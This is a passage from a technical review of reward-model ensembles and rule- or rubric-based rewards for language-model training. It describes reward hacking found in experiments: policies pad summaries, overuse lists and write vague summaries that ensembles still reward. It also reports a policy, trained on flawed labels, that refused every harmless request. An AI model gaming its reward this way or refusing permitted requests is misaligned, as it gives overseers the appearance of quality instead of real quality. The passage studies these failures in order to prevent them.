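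The most direct successor to WARM is *UMM-RM*, which merges parts of one reward model instead of several complete ones. It copies some of the network's layers into eight parallel versions, called experts. One expert processes every token, and a router chooses which of the other seven to use. After the experts are trained on preference data, UMM-RM averages them back into ordinary layers. The always-active expert gets 75 percent of the weight in this average, and a short calibration on 1,000 preference pairs divides the rest among the other seven.

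In tests with PPO and 1.1-billion-parameter reward models, *UMM-RM* generally reached higher gold scores than a three-member WARM and than four-member score ensembles, including those with worst-case and uncertainty-weighted scoring. This held when the router used four or six experts per token during training. The merged model ran as fast as a single reward model, while the ensemble took about four times as long. The merged model took two hours to train, compared with one for a single model and four for the ensemble.

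The responses differed only slightly in quality. GPT-4.1 nano judged that the policy trained with the six-expert version beat the policy trained with the mean ensemble in 22.0 percent of comparisons, lost in 17.6 percent and tied in the rest. The policy trained with the four-expert version lost more often than it won.

The gold score also still fell after its peak. With six experts, merging may have made this worse, because the merged model's gold score reached a higher peak and then fell, while the unmerged version's generally rose throughout training. With four experts, the merged model reached high gold scores sooner and then held fairly steady. The gold reward model was trained on the same preference data as the models it was used to evaluate, so it could easily have missed errors that came from that data.

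## Which errors do all ensemble members share, and why does averaging keep them?

An ensemble can remove an error only if some of its members don't make it. But the members usually start from the same pretrained language model and learn from the same preference data, so they can easily pick up the same errors.

### An early warning

Gleave and Irving (2022) measured how well disagreement between members predicts error in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. Human labels are too inconsistent to show exactly how wrong a reward model is, so Gleave and Irving trained one reward model on all their human comparisons of summaries, treated its predictions as the truth, and used it to relabel part of the data. They then trained ensembles on the relabeled part and compared the members' disagreement about each pair of summaries with the ensemble's actual error.

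The Spearman correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its error was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42, where 1 means the two rank the pairs identically and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. Squaring 0.36 gives 0.13, so even the very large ensemble's disagreement accounted for only about 13 percent of the variation in error. Training each member on its own random sample of the data made no significant difference.

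Gleave and Irving thought a trade-off explained this result. A reward model has to stay close to its pretrained model to benefit from what that model learned, but members that all stay close to the same model end up alike. They suggested pretraining several smaller language models instead of one large one, but didn't try it.

### Twenty-five reward models per task

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, ran that experiment. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. Copies of the same size differed only in their random seed, which set the starting parameters and determined which part of the pretraining text each copy saw. The team then fine-tuned every copy five times with different seeds. This produced 25 reward models for each size and each of three tasks:

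- **Reddit summaries:** The reward models learned from human choices between summaries of Reddit posts.
- **Assistant replies:** They learned from human choices between replies in a conversation.
- **Accurate news summaries:** They learned from labeled examples to estimate whether a text supports a statement, and scored each summary by whether the article supported it.

The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points, but their scores diverged when they were used to select responses. Under one 3-billion-parameter reward model, the highest-scoring of 64 Reddit summaries scored 2.21 points above an average summary. The gain was 1.96 points under models with the same pretraining but different fine-tuning, and 1.68 under models with different pretraining. About a quarter of the apparent gain was therefore specific to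 one model, and rescoring with models that shared its pretraining removed less than half of that excess.

The team next built ensembles of five reward models. Some ensembles used models with different pretraining seeds, and others used models that shared their pretraining and differed only in fine-tuning. The policy wrote 64 candidates for each Reddit summary and 32 for each assistant reply. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the response selected by the ensemble's mean score beat a response from the unoptimized policy. A larger T5 reward model provided the gold reward.

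| Task and reward model size | Single model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reddit summaries, 220M | 68.5 | 70.0 | 72.1 |
| Reddit summaries, 770M | 79.2 | 81.4 | 85.0 |
| Reddit summaries, 3B | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.0 |
| Assistant replies, 220M | 72.7 | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| Assistant replies, 770M | 75.9 | 77.6 | 79.2 |
| Assistant replies, 3B | 77.9 | 80.5 | 81.6 |

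Separate pretraining gave the best result in every row. For Reddit summaries with the largest reward models, it raised the win rate by 4.7 points over a single model, while separate fine-tuning raised it by 2.0. But a larger reward model helped about as much as a diverse ensemble. An ensemble of five separately pretrained 770-million-parameter models reached 85.0 percent, and a single 3-billion-parameter model reached 85.3.

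The formula for combining the scores mattered less than the choice of members. The plain mean usually performed best or close to it, and subtracting the standard deviation from it helped slightly, only with the smaller reward models on Reddit summaries. By contrast, Coste and colleagues found a clear advantage for conservative formulas when labels were noisy.

Reinforcement learning moved the policies much further than best-of-n did, and the gold reward often fell. On assistant replies with the smallest reward models, halving the KL penalty coefficient from 0.05 to 0.025 lowered the gold reward from 1.03 to −0.35 for a single reward model. For ensembles of five, it fell from 1.50 to 0.04 when the members had different fine-tuning seeds and from 1.75 to 1.22 when they had different pretraining seeds. With ensembles of larger, separately pretrained reward models, the gold reward did not fall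 when the coefficient was halved.

That last result looks better than it is, because the gold reward model was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on this data, to compare responses. Ensembles still beat single reward models in these comparisons, but the comparisons showed more overoptimization, as win rates fell when policies moved away from their starting point.

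### The hacks that survived

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked at how the trained policies had changed. They found several hacks that separately pretrained ensembles of 770-million-parameter reward models had not stopped.

The share of assistant replies written as lists rose to roughly 50 percent, compared with about 8 percent of answers in the preference data. Reddit summaries doubled in length, and a measure of how much they copied from the post also doubled. News summaries became shorter and mentioned fewer numbers. Policies trained against individual members generally changed in the same ways, though the share of lists reached around 50 percent for only three of the five members.

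These hacks probably have different causes. Raters slightly preferred summaries that were longer or copied more, so every member could learn those preferences from the data, and reinforcement learning exaggerated them. The lists are harder to explain, because they were equally common among preferred and rejected answers.

The short news summaries may be scored correctly. A vague summary without numbers makes few claims that could contradict the article, so it can deserve a high score for accuracy. But the reward doesn't measure how informative the summary is, and making the ensemble more diverse doesn't help if none of its members measures this. Consistent with this, ensembles brought little improvement on this task, and pretraining the members separately made almost no difference.

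The team tracked these changes only for ensembles that used the mean. A penalty for disagreement might have reduced the lists somewhat, since two members favored them less. Features that all five members rewarded would have produced much less disagreement to penalize.

### Far from the data, members extrapolate alike

Disagreement among ensemble members is a fairly good guide to uncertainty when two responses are close in quality and resemble the training data. Optimization moves the policy toward responses far from that data. According to Eisenstein and colleagues, disagreement on those responses is too low because all members can extend the same pattern in the same wrong direction.

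Suppose that preferred summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones, and five reward models each learned to add between 0.018 and 0.022 points per word. This length bias does little harm on the data, which contain only short summaries. The policy then adds 100 words of padding, and the five scores rise by 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 points. The mean rises by 2.0 and the minimum by 1.8. The variance is only 0.02, so an uncertainty penalty with λ = 0.5 subtracts only 0.01 points from the mean. The mean, the minimum and the penalized mean all reward the padding almost in full.

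Reward models can all overrate padding and still disagree about which padded summary is best. During reinforcement learning on Reddit summaries, the team's reward models agreed less and less about how to rank the policy's outputs, especially if they had different pretraining. This seems to contradict the explanation above, but each ranking compared five summaries of one post by the same policy. Once all five are long, a shared preference for length has little effect on their order, and the members' remaining differences mostly determine it.

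Eisenstein and colleagues expect similar failures from other methods, such as dropout, whose uncertainty estimates don't depend on distance from the training data. The uncertainty estimates from the Bayesian linear head in *RewardUQ* do depend on that distance, at least in the network's representation space, so the method is a natural candidate to test against these hacks.

### What pretraining leaves behind

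*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examines more directly what a reward model keeps from pretraining. It compares reward models built on Llama with others built on Gemma, two families of open language models, by scoring every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

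One developer trained two reward models on the same preference data, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama version to variants of "Freedom". The pattern extended to ten leading reward models, where those built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", and those built on Gemma to words about relationships. The underlying language models already showed the same difference before any preference training.

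Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on both bases with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early in training but stopped closing about a third of the way through. Removing most of the difference between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 pairs, and even then both still differed from a third family, Qwen. Coste and colleagues trained their ensembles on about 46,000 pairs, and Eisenstein and colleagues trained their assistant reward models on about 22,000.

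The study shows that ordinary amounts of preference data don't erase what a reward model inherits from pretraining. An ensemble built entirely on Llama would share Llama's leanings, and its scores would not show that those leanings came from pretraining rather than from the raters. However, a high score for "Freedom" isn't an error in itself, and one-word answers are very different from the essays and code that policies write.

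### The conflict with weight averaging

Weight averaging usually requires ensemble members to share the same pretraining. Developers who use it this way give up the diversity that comes from separate pretraining, which was the most useful kind in the experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues.

The p² effect doesn't make up for this, because it doesn't suppress errors that every member inherits. For their evaluation, though, Ramé and colleagues chose a gold reward model with different pretraining from the members, and named this as one reason it could detect hacking.

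Score ensembles that save compute through a shared backbone or LoRA face the same conflict, because their members share the part of the network where inherited errors are likely to be. Five separately pretrained models avoid this, but pretraining takes far more compute than fine-tuning. Eisenstein and colleagues published their 15 pretrained copies so that others could study such ensembles without repeating the pretraining.

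A compromise, which neither team tested, would be to average weights within each pretraining seed and scores across seeds. The 25 reward models for a task would become five averaged models, and the policy would train against their combined scores.

Some methods that align separately trained networks before averaging their weights work only if the networks are very wide, in one case 32 times the normal width. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) reports that sufficiently wide networks can be merged without any alignment if the merged network's output is rescaled. The merged network then behaves like an ensemble of the originals. If this worked for reward models, one could pretrain them separately and still run a single network, but making the network much wider would offset some or all of the compute saved.

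### Shared and member-specific error

In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) calculate how much protection an ensemble loses when its members' errors are correlated. They write each member's score as the true quality of the response plus an error. They focus on errors that vary between responses to the same prompt, because an error that is the same for every response can't change which one scores highest.

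Suppose that there are J members, that each member's error has variance σ², and that the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. The error of the mean score then has variance

σ² · (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

The variance of the sum of the members' errors contains J individual variances of σ² and J(J − 1) covariances of ρσ². Taking the mean divides this total by J², which gives ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/J. As J grows, the second term, which comes from the member-specific part of the error, approaches zero. The first term comes from the shared part, and averaging does not reduce it.

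The same result gives an effective number of members, the number of independent reward models that would reduce the error equally well:

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

Survey statisticians have long used this formula for samples in which people from the same place tend to give similar answers. As the number of members grows without limit, the formula's value approaches 1/ρ.

| Correlation ρ | 5 members | 20 members | Unlimited members |
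| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5.0 | 20.0 | no limit |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.75 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

At a correlation of 0.5, five members are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and adding more can't raise that above 2. Lowering the correlation to 0.25 makes five members equivalent to 2.5, so it helps more than adding any number of members would. This is consistent with the advantage of separate pretraining, although Eisenstein and colleagues didn't measure the correlation.

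### Choosing the best of K responses

Best-of-n sampling favors responses that happen to have large positive errors. Afrin and Shihab derive a limit on this effect, writing K for the number of candidates. If v is the variance of the ensemble's error, the score of the winning response overstates its quality on average by at most

√(2v · log K)

plus any constant error for the prompt. The proof bounds the largest of the K errors. For any positive number t, e^(t · largest error) can't exceed the sum of e^(t · error) over all K candidates. If the errors have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution, each term of that sum averages at most e^(t²v/2). Taking logarithms shows that the largest error averages at most

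(log K)/t + tv/2

This expression is smallest at t = √(2 log K / v), where it equals √(2v · log K).

The table shows this calculation for K = 64. Its last column gives the number of candidates at which a single reward model would have the same bound.

| Ensemble | Error variance v | Bound on overstatement | Equivalent K for a single model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One member | σ² | 2.9σ | 64 |
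| Five independent members | 0.2σ² | 1.3σ | about 2 |
| Five members, ρ = 0.5 | 0.6σ² | 2.2σ | about 12 |
| Unlimited members, ρ = 0.5 | 0.5σ² | 2.0σ | 8 |

By this measure, searching 64 candidates with five independent members is about as safe as choosing between two with a single model. A correlation of 0.5 between the members' errors removes most of that benefit. The five correlated members still allow a wider search than a single model, since their bound reaches 2.9σ at K = 1,024 and the single model's reaches it at K = 64. But their bound keeps growing with K, so the ensemble only delays the problem.

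The formula gives an upper bound, and actual overstatement is usually well below it. Afrin and Shihab simulated 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and K with normally distributed errors, and average overstatement never exceeded 56 percent of the bound. They also derived a bound on regret, the difference in quality between the best candidate and the one the ensemble selects. This bound is twice as large, and simulated regret never exceeded 12 percent of it.

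The bound is less informative about reinforcement learning. It still holds when a search adapts to earlier scores, but only if the errors keep the same average and spread throughout. Policy training can break that condition by moving toward responses that every ensemble member scores too highly. The hacks that Eisenstein and colleagues report look like examples of this, so a correlation measured on ordinary responses may make an ensemble look safer than it will be during training.

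### Why disagreement cannot reveal shared error

The variance formula has a counterpart for disagreement, measured as the variance of the members' scores. If the members have the same constant error for a prompt, the expected disagreement is

σ² · (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

This quantity and the variance of the mean's error always add up to σ². So for a given amount of error per member, an ensemble is more exposed to shared error when its members agree more. The table shows this for five members with σ² = 1.

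| Correlation ρ | Error variance of the mean | Expected disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

Low disagreement can also mean that the members make few errors of any kind. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone can't distinguish this case from one where the members share the same errors. Suppose five members all give a padded answer a 6 and a concise answer a 4. They could give these scores because the padded answer really is worth 6, or because it is worth 3 and every member overrates it by 3.

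In general, one can add any amount h to the quality of a response and subtract h from every member's error without changing a single score:

quality + error = (quality + h) + (error − h)

The amount h can differ from response to response, so it can change which response is truly best. No calculation that uses only the members' scores can detect this change, whether it takes their mean, minimum, variance or something more elaborate. Detecting shared error requires either outside information, such as a verified answer or a fresh human rating, or an assumption about how the errors behave.

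This helps to explain why Gleave and Irving found such weak correlations. Adding members to an ensemble makes its measure of disagreement more precise, but that measure still misses the error that all members share. They speculated that thousands of members might be enough for good uncertainty estimates, but even thousands would not be enough if much of the error is shared.

Despite the proof, disagreement between ensemble members can still point to ambiguous prompts or to places where new labels would help one of the members. Afrin and Shihab tried this in a small pilot, comparing policies trained on high-disagreement prompts with policies trained on random prompts. The high-disagreement prompts gave slightly better scores in all three training runs, but the average difference was too small to rule out chance.

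### Tests on real reward models

Afrin and Shihab measured shared error in an ensemble of four reward models, two built on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral. Two small language models wrote 32 responses to each prompt, and a reward model built on Llama provided the gold reward. The four members were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to an average error correlation of 0.5 to 0.6.

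Using all four ensemble members instead of one DeBERTa model reduced overstatement by 33 percent for one language model and 46 percent for the other, but reduced regret by only 10 and 16 percent. So the ensemble's scores improved much more than its choices did. The comparison is rough because it doesn't separate the effect of having more members from that of having these particular members.

Errors in the gold reward model also distort the measurement. If the gold model overrates a response, all the members appear to underrate it. Afrin and Shihab show that independent noise with variance τ² in the gold reward adds exactly τ² to the apparent variance of the ensemble's error but leaves disagreement unchanged. In a simulation with a true variance of 0.625, noise with a variance of 1 raised the estimate to 1.626. The real ensemble may therefore be equivalent to somewhat more than 1.5 independent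 members.

Two gold rewards can correct for this if their errors are independent. The ensemble's errors are measured against each gold reward, and the noise cancels on average in the covariance between the two measurements. This worked in the simulation, with an estimate of 0.623. But real reward models make doubtful gold rewards. The team compared the rankings of a reward model built on Llama with those of one built on Mistral and found a correlation of 0.42 on math problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where responses that one model ranked higher tended to rank lower with the other.

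For a cleaner test, the team used GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems whose answers a program can check. A small language model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and the team evaluated all 31 combinations of five reward models on 120 test problems. The mean of all five selected a correct solution for 10.0 percent of the problems. The worst-case and uncertainty-penalized formulas reached 10.8 percent, and the best single reward model reached 7.5 percent, but none of these results differed from the five-model mean by a statistically reliable amount. Averaged over all combinations of each size, five members did beat one by 2.8 percentage points.

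A perfect selector would have solved about 37 percent of the problems, so the full ensemble missed nearly three quarters of those for which a correct solution was available. Shared error could explain these misses, but correct solutions could also have been hard to find because the language model got only about 3 percent of its solutions right. The result comes from a single small model and one kind of task, so it is weak evidence about stronger policies.

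Verified answers can also, in principle, guarantee a limit on how far the ensemble's errors can mislead a search. Afrin and Shihab derived a formula that calculates this upper limit from a sample of checked responses. With their 80 pairs of responses, the estimated error variance was typically 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, so the guarantee, though valid, was uninformative. They calculate that a useful guarantee would need about 100,000 pairs.

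## How is a reward built from separate rules?

While the models in an ensemble all estimate the overall quality of a response, a rubric gives one estimate for each of several separate quantities, such as whether a medical answer states the right dose and whether it mentions side effects.

In an ensemble, the other members dilute one member's error, and disagreement between members is a warning. With a rubric, if a judge wrongly credits a rule that carries half of the weight, the reward rises by half of its full range. The other verdicts don't reveal the mistake, because a response can properly pass one rule and fail another. Penalizing disagreement between rules would therefore make no sense.

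Rule decomposition instead relies on easier questions. Judging whether a response contains an apology is easier than judging how good the response is, so each judgment should be wrong less often.

### Sparrow: a reward model that reads the rule

An early system of this kind was Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that can search the web. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes its 23 rules, which include bans on threats, financial advice and claims to have feelings. In one task, human raters chose the best of several replies. In the other, they received a single rule, tried to make the chatbot break it, and recorded whether it had.

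The choices between replies were used to train an ordinary preference reward model. The 14,576 dialogues from the second task were used mainly to train a rule reward model, a fine-tuned language model with 70 billion parameters. This model takes a dialogue, the text of one rule and the question of whether Sparrow followed that rule, and outputs the probability of each answer. Because the rule is part of the input, one network can judge compliance with all 23 rules.

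Sparrow's training used reinforcement learning with the reward

preference score + mean of the rule scores − penalties for length and bad formatting

after rescaling the preference and rule scores to comparable ranges. The finished system also generates eight candidate replies for each user message and shows the one with the highest value of

preference factor × (rule₁ × rule₂ × … × rule_n)^(1/n)

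Here each rule score is the probability that the reply follows the rule, and the second factor is the geometric mean of these probabilities. If a reply certainly follows 22 rules and certainly breaks one, the ordinary mean of the 23 probabilities is 0.96, but the geometric mean is zero. A single clear violation therefore rules out a candidate reply, whereas during training a good preference score could offset it.

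People who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8 percent of conversations. Training on preferences alone had made replies more popular but increased violations, so the rule scores added something the preference score lacked. But Sparrow was no better than the baselines at avoiding stereotypes, insults, or medical and legal advice, partly because the team limited data collection on some of these rules to protect the raters.

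Glaese and colleagues also compared specific rules with one general rule against harmful statements. Raters agreed more with the specific rules, scoring 0.53 compared with 0.37 for the general rule, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. In pairs of dialogues where only one broke a rule, the rule reward model gave the violation the higher risk 85 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for a single classifier of harm. The two models were also fine-tuned differently, so the rules may not explain the whole gap.

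### Rule Based Rewards: propositions with fitted weights

OpenAI's version replaced most of the human labels with a language model's verdicts. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, wanted a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests briefly and politely without refusing harmless ones. They had noticed that language models classify one narrow feature more accurately than they rate a response against a long policy. Their method has four steps:

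1. The researchers break the policy into propositions, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response contains judgmental language".
2. A language model, the grader, answers yes or no to each proposition. Its probability of answering yes becomes a feature, φ.
3. A few additional features describe combinations. For instance, the probability that a refusal is "ideal" comes from multiplying the probabilities of the relevant propositions.
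4. A weighted sum of the features is added to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness.

total reward = helpfulness reward + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

There are 18 to 23 features, depending on whether the policy should comply, refuse outright or decline with sympathy. To find the weights, the team had a language model write four responses of known rank to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a dangerous request, these might be a perfect refusal, two clumsy refusals and a response with the forbidden content. The weights then minimize the loss

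max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse response − total reward of the better one)

which is zero once the better response leads by at least 1 point. Suppose the helpfulness model gives a set of dangerous instructions 4 points and a polite refusal 1 point. The loss reaches zero only if the rules favor the refusal by 4 points. Fitting thus makes the rules strong enough to overrule the helpfulness model where the policy requires it, and it takes a few minutes on a laptop.

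The researchers labeled only 518 responses by hand, to tune the grader's instructions. The largest grader judged propositions correctly 93.6 percent of the time and the smallest 43.8 percent, so the method depends on a capable grader.

The table shows how the trained policies scored when team members rated responses without knowing which policy wrote them. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the other two columns.

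| Training | Safe responses (%) | Harmless requests not refused (%) | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6 | 98.1 | 95.8 |
| With human safety labels | 100.0 | 84.7 | 91.7 |
| With Rule Based Rewards | 97.3 | 97.0 | 97.1 |

The rules did better than human safety labels because they caused far fewer needless refusals, although the human labels produced the safest policy. The rules' lead over the helpfulness-only policy is 1.3 points, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8, so it could be due to chance.

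Mu and colleagues also describe how preference data can fail to convey a rule. In their first set of human labels, only a third of the harmless prompts included a refusal marked as a bad response. The policy trained on this data refused every harmless request in the test, and the team had to correct the data before making the comparison above. A rule applied directly during training penalizes a needless refusal whenever one occurs.

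Sparrow and Rule Based Rewards both keep a learned score for qualities that the rules don't cover, so a policy can still exploit that score's errors. Mu and colleagues expected rules for something as subjective as a good essay to be hard to write, and suggested using human preference data for such qualities.

### Rubrics written for each prompt

Two methods from 2025 drop the learned preference score and write a new set of rules for every prompt. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied this to medicine and science. A language model reads the question and a reference answer, then writes 7 to 20 rubric items and marks each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. For a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis, the rubric gives 5 points for recommending about 150 milliequivalents over the first four hours, 3 points for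 showing the calculation, and fewer points for less important details. A judge grades 16 responses to each question, and GRPO updates the policy.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) uses a language model to list the ways that responses of varying quality could fall short. Each way becomes a checklist item, which the model also rates for importance from 0 to 100. A judge then scores a response on each item, also from 0 to 100. If a short program can check an item exactly, such as whether the text contains the letter R at least three times, the method averages the program's result with the judge's score. The average over all items, weighted by importance, determines which of two responses is better. The policy learns from these pairs through direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model.

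The method uses the mean of 25 scores from the judge for each rubric item. These scores all estimate the same quantity, but they come from the same model given the same text, so averaging does not remove any errors they share.

### From verdicts to a reward

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a formula that covers both desirable features, which have positive weights, and faults, which have negative ones. With g = 1 if the judge finds the feature or fault in the response and g = 0 otherwise, the reward is

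R = [Σ w·g over desirable features + Σ |w|·(1 − g) over faults] / Σ |w| over all items

The reward is the sum of the weights for each desirable feature a response has and each fault it avoids, divided by the total weight of all items. The division keeps the reward between 0 and 1, however many items there are.

A rubric might have two desirable features, weighted 5 and 3, and a fault weighted −2. The absolute weights add up to 10. A response that has only the first feature and lacks the fault scores (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7. If it also has the fault, it scores 5/10 = 0.5.

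| First feature (5) | Second feature (3) | Fault (−2) | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | Avoided | 1.0 |
| Yes | Yes | Committed | 0.8 |
| Yes | No | Avoided | 0.7 |
| Yes | No | Committed | 0.5 |
| No | No | Avoided | 0.2 |
| No | No | Committed | 0.0 |

An empty response scores 0.2 for avoiding the fault. Some methods instead subtract the weights of any faults, divide by the positive weights alone (here 8) and set negative results to zero, so the empty response scores 0. The choice of method makes no difference to GRPO in most cases, because its advantages don't depend on the zero point or scale of the rewards. The exception is a response with the fault and no desirable features. Its score rises from −0.25 to 0, the same as the empty response's, so it isn't penalized for the fault.

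The weights also don't fully determine how much each rule matters. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a rule's gain as the judge's average score for responses that meet the rule minus its average score for those that don't. The rule's effective weight is its nominal weight times its gain. With yes-or-no verdicts, the gain is the rate of correct credit minus the rate of false credit. If a judge credits one rule in 95 percent of the responses that meet it and 5 percent of those that don't, the gain is 0.9. Another rule with the same nominal weight but rates of 70 and 40 percent has a gain of 0.3, so it has a third of the influence. A rule that the judge grades at random has no influence on average and adds only noise.

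In tests by Fan and colleagues with a 7-billion-parameter judge and yes-or-no verdicts, the gain averaged 0.71, with a standard deviation of about 0.37 across rules. When they tried to correct for this in continuous scores by dividing each rule's score by its gain, using the true labels, the share of response groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3 to 70.3 percent. Dividing by a small gain also magnifies the noise in that rule's score. Limiting how far any single rule could separate two responses worked better.

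### Separate verdicts or one overall score

The formula above uses explicit aggregation, in which the judge grades every item and a fixed calculation combines the verdicts. In implicit aggregation, the judge sees the response and the whole rubric and gives one score, from 1 to 10 in the version that Gunjal and colleagues tested. They got somewhat better policies with implicit aggregation. They described fixed weights as easier to control but potentially brittle.

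Explicit aggregation records a grade for each item, so a developer can find an item that the judge wrongly credited and reword it or replace it with a program. However, grading k items takes roughly k times as much computation as producing one score, according to *Rubric-based Rewards in Reinforcement Learning*, an informal review.

With implicit aggregation, the judge can count a missing diagnosis more heavily than five correct details, even if the rubric's weights don't. But nobody can check how it weighed the items, and a bias toward long or confident answers can affect the entire score. The reward is again a single estimate of one quantity, though the rubric specifies what the judge should look for.

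### Adding the rules or requiring all of them

In the example above, a response with both desirable features and the fault scores 0.8, more than the 0.7 for a response with one feature and no fault. If the fault is a dangerous dose, that ranking is wrong. Any sum lets some items make up for others in this way, and a policy in training will tend to satisfy easy items instead of hard ones wherever they add as much reward. The checklist method has this problem too, because it trains on a weighted average even though it defines an acceptable response as one that meets every item.

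Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, found a way to keep the sum and still require everything at once. They worked with two learned reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. For each property i, they chose a reference response that was good enough, with score r_ref,i, and transformed the reward r_i into

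u_i = log σ(r_i − r_ref,i)

Under the Bradley-Terry model, σ(r_i − r_ref,i) is the probability that a rater prefers the response to the reference. If the judgments of the different properties are independent for a given response, the sum of the u_i is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good on every property, because adding logarithms multiplies the probabilities inside them.

Suppose a balanced response has a 0.9 probability of beating the reference on each of two properties, while a lopsided one has probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99. The corresponding raw scores are 2.2 and 2.2 for the balanced response and −0.2 and 4.6 for the lopsided one. Both pairs add up to 4.4, so training on the raw sum favors neither response. The products of the probabilities are 0.81 and about 0.45, so with a KL coefficient of 1, the transformed reward favors the balanced response by a factor of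 about 1.8.

The transformation also flattens very high scores. Raising the probability of beating the reference from 0.99 to 0.999 makes a response about 10 times as likely under the raw reward, but only 1.01 times as likely under the transformed one. The policy therefore gains less from pushing one reward model's score into the range where it is least reliable.

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the transformed sum produced more responses that were above the median on both properties than the best weighted sum did, even when the policy had moved only a little from its starting point. Overoptimization is slight that close to the start, so they attributed that part of the gain to requiring both properties.

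With yes-or-no verdicts, multiplying the scores gives 1 if a response meets every rule and 0 otherwise. Meeting some rules then can't make up for breaking another, but the product is a poor training signal. If a policy meets each of ten rules with an independent probability of 0.8, only 11 percent of its responses meet them all. In a group of eight responses, there is a 40 percent chance that none does, and the group then provides no learning signal for GRPO because all the rewards are equal. Grading errors also do more damage than they would with a sum. If a judge wrongly marks 5 percent of met rules as broken and its errors are independent, 40 percent of the responses that meet all ten rules would score 0. With an equally weighted sum, the same errors would lower the reward for responses that meet every rule by only 5 percent on average.

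*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests a compromise that sorts each rubric's items into two to five groups, gives credit for a group only if all its items are met, and adds up the credit. Meeting an item raises the expected reward in proportion to the probability that the rest of its group is met. If a group has two other items, each met independently half the time, meeting the third adds on average a quarter of the group's weight.

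The study trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on medical questions and changed how the reward combined the rubric items without changing their wording. A language model then graded the responses against detailed rubrics similar to those used in training and against separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly.

| Reward used in training | Detailed rubrics | Physicians' criteria |
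| --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained policy) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of items | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Sum of all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |

The weighted sum had lowered the policy's score on the physicians' criteria. Grouping the items recovered about a third of that loss, and using a single overall score recovered slightly more, but both remained well below the untrained policy. When group scores are added together, a gain in one group can still offset a loss in another.

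Strictness doesn't seem to explain the improvement. In a version with rewritten groups, partial credit within each group scored 36.3, about the same as all-or-nothing credit at 36.8. Merging all the items into one group scored 36.9, but in about two thirds of the sampled sets of responses, every response then received the same reward. In all the better variants, no item earns points entirely on its own.

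The result also depends on the subject. On science questions, the weighted sum lowered the policy's performance by about 11 points, and regrouping the original items or asking for one overall score recovered at most 3.2 of them. The science items often required a full derivation, which a policy can't satisfy by mentioning a term. Rewriting the groups as combined requirements, each with a condition that cancels its credit, recovered 7.5 points.

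## Do rule-based rewards resist overoptimization better than one learned score?

In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues argue that when developers collapse a complex goal into one number, a policy can easily raise that number through superficial features. This is one argument for rules, since separate criteria should leave fewer such shortcuts. But the argument doesn't identify which shortcuts matter most.

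In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that, in a simplified setting, most of the harm from scoring errors comes from errors on the highest-scoring responses. They argue that rubrics are well suited to reducing those errors.

### Why the top of the scale matters most

The theorem measures a response's true quality by its rank among the starting policy's responses to the same prompt, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The proxy reward may put these responses in a different order. Let u be a response's rank under the proxy and q(u) its true rank. Training with a KL penalty of strength λ then gives each response a weight proportional to e^(u/λ), so the average true rank of the trained policy's responses is

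average of q(u)·e^(u/λ) / average of e^(u/λ)

with both averages taken over all u from 0 to 1. This is also the policy's win rate, the probability that one of its responses beats a random response from the starting policy. The KL divergence depends only on λ, so a proxy with the wrong order uses up just as much KL as a correct one.

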